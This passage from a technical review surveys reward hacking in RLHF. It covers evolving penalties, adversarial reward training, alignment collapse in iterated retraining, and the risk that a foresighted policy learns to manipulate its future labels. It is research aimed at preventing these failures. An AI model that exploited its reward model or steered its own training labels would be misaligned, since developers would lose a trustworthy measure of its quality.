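In RLHF on general assistant prompts, policies trained against the improved reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training. In a separate experiment with a gold model, peak quality improved only slightly. The method therefore mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training, by giving them more steps before the policy becomes worse than the starting policy.

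The adversary gains little from exploits that both reward models score highly, so it will tend to miss biases they share. Bukharin and colleagues also note that overoptimised policies in ordinary training often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Training on gibberish may do little to correct these quirks. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

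### Writing penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model frozen and change the reward around it. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses every five training steps, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit in words. A smaller model then checks every response for all the habits on the list. The reward is

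reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the response).

A response that scores 2 and shows three of the habits therefore earns 0.5. The system removes a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

The Dynalize experiments covered counselling conversations and short stories, using reward models trained on the preferences of psychologists and readers. Language models judged the results on separate benchmarks.

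| Training method | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, final | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced this kind of repetition and allowed longer training, though quality still fell slightly after its peak. Two other judge models also favoured the counselling model trained with penalties.

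Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the better response showed none of the listed habits and the worse one showed at least one, then added them to the original 30,000 comparisons. Accuracy on test data hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy still exploited the retrained reward model, mostly through different habits. This shows that removing known exploits can leave many others, but it was one retraining round with automatically chosen labels, so it does not show that repeated human relabelling would fail.

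The penalties are based on a language model's assessment of good counselling, and no psychologists judged the final policies. Some of the 20 penalties are debatable, such as those for explaining why an exercise works or for restating at length what the client has said. Psychologists may have favoured these habits for good reasons, in which case the penalties override real preferences.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics. Every five steps, a language model can propose changes to the criteria, how the system scores them, or how it combines the scores. The system tests each proposal on the same recent responses and keeps it only if it fixes the identified problem without spoiling useful scores. On writing and role-play, the resulting policies beat those trained with fixed rubrics, according to three judge models.

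### Costs compared with human relabelling

| Method | Added cost | Open-ended tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 19% more running time | Summaries, short chat answers |
| R2M | Small updates to two parts of the reward model | Chat, summaries |
| Cooper | A reward-model update and rewritten solutions at every step | None |
| Adversarial training | Three times the GPU time of ordinary RLHF | General assistant prompts |
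| Evolving penalties | A language model checks every response | Counselling, stories |

All of these methods are faster than collecting human labels. The two rounds of adversarial training take about 32 hours on one or two eight-GPU machines. A 200-step run with evolving penalties checks 102,400 responses, and collecting that many human comparisons at Anthropic's 2022 pace would take about 23 weeks.

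The savings are less certain on open-ended tasks because the experiments on reweighting, adversarial training and evolving penalties also used automatic judges to measure final quality. If those judges share a bias with the models that supplied the corrections, the results will look better than they are. A little human work could reduce this risk. For example, psychologists could review the 20 counselling penalties much faster than they could label thousands of new conversations.

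## When does updating the reward model make matters worse?

In iterated RLHF, people compare responses generated by the policy, and the next reward model learns from those comparisons. The policy therefore influences the reward it will later be trained on. Standard algorithms such as PPO don't account for this influence, because they treat the reward model as fixed within each round. This usually does little harm, but under some conditions the policy and the reward model can settle on bad responses even when every label is correct.

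### The policy's effect on its next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, since its parameters θ determine which responses people label. The reward model is the follower, and retraining moves its parameters to φ*(θ), the values that best fit those labels. The policy's full objective is its reward after the reward model has responded:

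F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the average score minus the KL penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of F is

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The rest is the parameter-steering term, which PPO leaves out. It measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model, and how that in turn alters the policy's score.

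The earlier example of answer length shows what can go wrong. In that example, an answer of L hundred words had a true quality of L − L²/8, which peaked at 2 for 400 words. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter w and scores an answer w · L. For simplicity, suppose also that people score each answer instead of comparing pairs, and that the policy's answers are all about the same length. Retraining then sets w to 1 − L/8, which makes the score equal to the true quality at the current length.

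| Length in words | w after retraining | Score and true quality | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Each retraining corrects the score, but the new reward model still scores longer answers higher. The policy keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 800 words, where quality is zero. A policy that followed the sum of the two terms would stop at 400 words.

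Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse. They explain informally that the policy has already moved to new errors by the time retraining corrects the old ones. Even when collapse occurs, freezing the reward model is not necessarily better. With w frozen at 0.5, the policy in the example would lengthen its answers past 800 words and quality would fall below zero.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) draws the same distinction for models that change the data they later train on. It separates stable models, which retraining on their own data would leave unchanged, from optimal ones. The 800-word policy is stable but far from optimal. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. One is that the data must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. A weak KL penalty makes the reaction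 stronger, because a small change in scores then shifts the optimal policy much further.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

If retraining fits the labels well, the average score of the policy's responses ends up close to their average label. A policy that maximises its score after retraining is therefore roughly maximising its labels, and it gains nothing from an error that the next retraining will remove. This is why foresighted policy optimisation, the remedy Gauthier and colleagues propose, adds the steering term to the reward.

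Calculating the term exactly would mean inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. The researchers instead use an approximation that considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score:

correction = −(score − true quality) · S,

where S measures how sensitive the score is to training. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. The formula needs the true quality, which developers don't have, so a second version estimates the correction from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a response's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the correction is −0.4 times a chosen weight. This "lookahead" version needs no extra labels.

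### The toy problem and the language model

In the main toy experiment, the policy picked points in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality peaked at one target point. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It received five new examples in each of 4,000 rounds and trained on only the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the target and then drifted away. It reached the target when training included the correction, which was calculated from true quality.

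Two changes to the reward model also helped a great deal, without any correction to the policy. Widening each hidden layer to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping every example since the start brought the policy close to the target even with the small network, but keeping only 500 did not work reliably. The original set-up was extreme because by the end it had discarded all but 50 of 20,000 examples.

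Gauthier and colleagues ran the language-model test on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A simulated judge supplied the preference labels for the reward model. Another language model then compared the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

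| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the judge, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63% result is hard to attribute to foresight alone. The correction used the judge to score all eight responses, whereas ordinary training used it only to label the selected response. The judge was also a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it scored each response by how likely that model was to write it. The correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting model, as a KL penalty does.

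The lookahead result is a fairer test, but the evidence is weak. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so the p-values don't account for differences between runs. The comparison also covers only the final policies, so it doesn't show that ordinary training made the language model worse over time.

The theory assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single best fit. Large neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and in the toy problem it failed at all 81 points the researchers checked. The theory also assumes that the reward model reaches its best fit before the policy changes. In the language-model test, the reward model received only 125 updates in total, all to its final layer.

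### When foresight is itself a risk

The case for foresight depends on the labels being right. The earlier answer with an invented statistic deserves 0, but hurried judges give it 3. If the reward model gives it 2, retraining on their labels would raise its score, so the correction calculated from those labels treats the answer as underrated and encourages it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child learns which career to value by asking one parent. The mother will say banking and the father medicine. Because a banker's reward is easier to earn, a child who wants a high reward asks the mother. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, and contrasts it with one that only uncovers facts the agent can't change. Learning from human labels fits the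 second description only to the extent that the policy can't influence the labellers.

Ignoring the steering term therefore has an advantage, because the policy doesn't learn to manipulate its future labels. Changes to other parts of training can remove that protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a prediction task in which a deliberately bad prediction made later ones easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but they often did when an outer loop periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Developers who pick among RLHF runs by their scores after retraining may unintentionally create a similar incentive.

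### Biases that travel with quality

Retraining can also go wrong when the policy's better responses share an irrelevant feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built policies whose good answers tended to contain a bias, such as a particular keyword or praise for a brand, while their poor answers did not. The comparisons recorded which response won but not why, so a reward model trained on them learned to favour the bias as well as the quality.

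In the keyword experiment, 41% of comparisons had the keyword only in the preferred response, and 0.1% had it only in the rejected one. PPO raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to almost 100%. But when two responses had similar content, the judge preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so labels on such pairs could teach the reward model to ignore the keyword.

However, a better reward model would not have fully solved the problem. Selecting the best of several responses with independently trained reward models still made the keyword more common, even though none of these models favoured it, because the better responses were the ones that contained it. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between bias and quality, selection no longer amplified the bias.

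Repeated retraining took several rounds to curb the bias. In the second and third rounds, the bias spread about as fast as in the first. It slowed in the fourth and was much weaker in the fifth, but by then quality was also improving more slowly. Retraining was slow to help because the optimised policy put the keyword in nearly every response. Most new comparisons had the keyword in both responses, so they diluted the misleading older comparisons without contradicting them.

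Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such strong links. Weaker links are plausible, since reward models already give higher scores to longer responses that are no better.

### Circular preferences and lost variety

Cyclic preferences can keep the loop from settling. Suppose people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because they judge each pair by a different quality. No single set of scores can represent this cycle. If the policy mostly writes A, new comparisons favour C. Once it mostly writes C, they favour B, and once it mostly writes B, they favour A again.

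Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when this happens for IPO, a relative of DPO with no separate reward model. Let s be the strength of each update (the inverse of the KL weight), λ the share of comparison responses drawn from the current policy, and α how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full reset. If each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, the policy circles without settling when

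α² + a²s²λ²/3 > 1.

With 70% preferences (a = 0.2), α = 0.5 and all responses drawn from the current policy, this happens once s exceeds 7.5. Drawing half the responses from a fixed source doubles the threshold to 15. If all responses came from a fixed source and α were below 1, the policy would always settle, so the updating causes the instability here.

When preferences are consistent, the policy instead concentrates on the top response, and with α = 1 it eventually produces nothing else. Training is meant to produce some concentration, but too much means the next round's comparisons add little new information.

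Chen and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of real responses. Lost variety is probably the more common danger, because only 118 sets of four responses had circular preferences, compared with 4,924 that were consistently ordered.

### Frequent checks during training

Developers can also put new judgements directly into the reward, without relying on the next reward model. In the random checks described earlier, Wang and colleagues penalised any overrating beyond a set tolerance, with heavier penalties when checks were rarer. The table shows how often language-model judges preferred the final policy's responses to the starting policy's.

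| Share of responses checked | Penalty per point of excess | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare checks with large penalties probably did badly because they made training erratic. A response overrated by half a point beyond the tolerance lost 25 points if checked at the 2% rate but 2.5 at the 20% rate, so at the lower rate the few responses that were penalised dominated the updates. Checking 5% of responses with no penalty gave a win rate of 68.0%, which suggests that the penalty mattered more than the extra gold scores.

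For people to judge 20% of the roughly 307,000 responses generated in these runs, they would have to label about 61,000, which would take 14 weeks at Anthropic's 2022 pace. The same effort could go into training a better reward model. In separate best-of-64 tests, the share of the proxy's gain that was not reflected in the gold scores fell from 42% to 17% when the reward models were trained on 80,000 pairs instead of 5,000. Nobody has directly compared these two uses of labels.

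### Why repeated rounds usually help

These failures are compatible with the favourable results for iterated RLHF. The best-performing set-up in Wolf and colleagues' experiments pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy each time. Pooling avoids the forgetting that contributed to collapse in the toy problem, and restarting stops one round's exploits from carrying over into the next.

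The reward model's capacity matters for the same reason pooling does. A reward model that can represent how quality changes across all the responses seen so far can correct a new error without reviving an old one. Neither capacity nor pooling helps when the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that policies and evaluators can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them, which is most likely when the judges also miss the fault.

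If each round compares only the current policy's responses with one another, even a pooled dataset may contain few direct comparisons between old and new behaviour. In the length example, people who compared the policy's 600-word answers with its earlier 400-word ones would choose the shorter answers, and retraining on those choices would make w negative. Including some responses from earlier policies in every batch takes little extra work and can catch a gradual decline.
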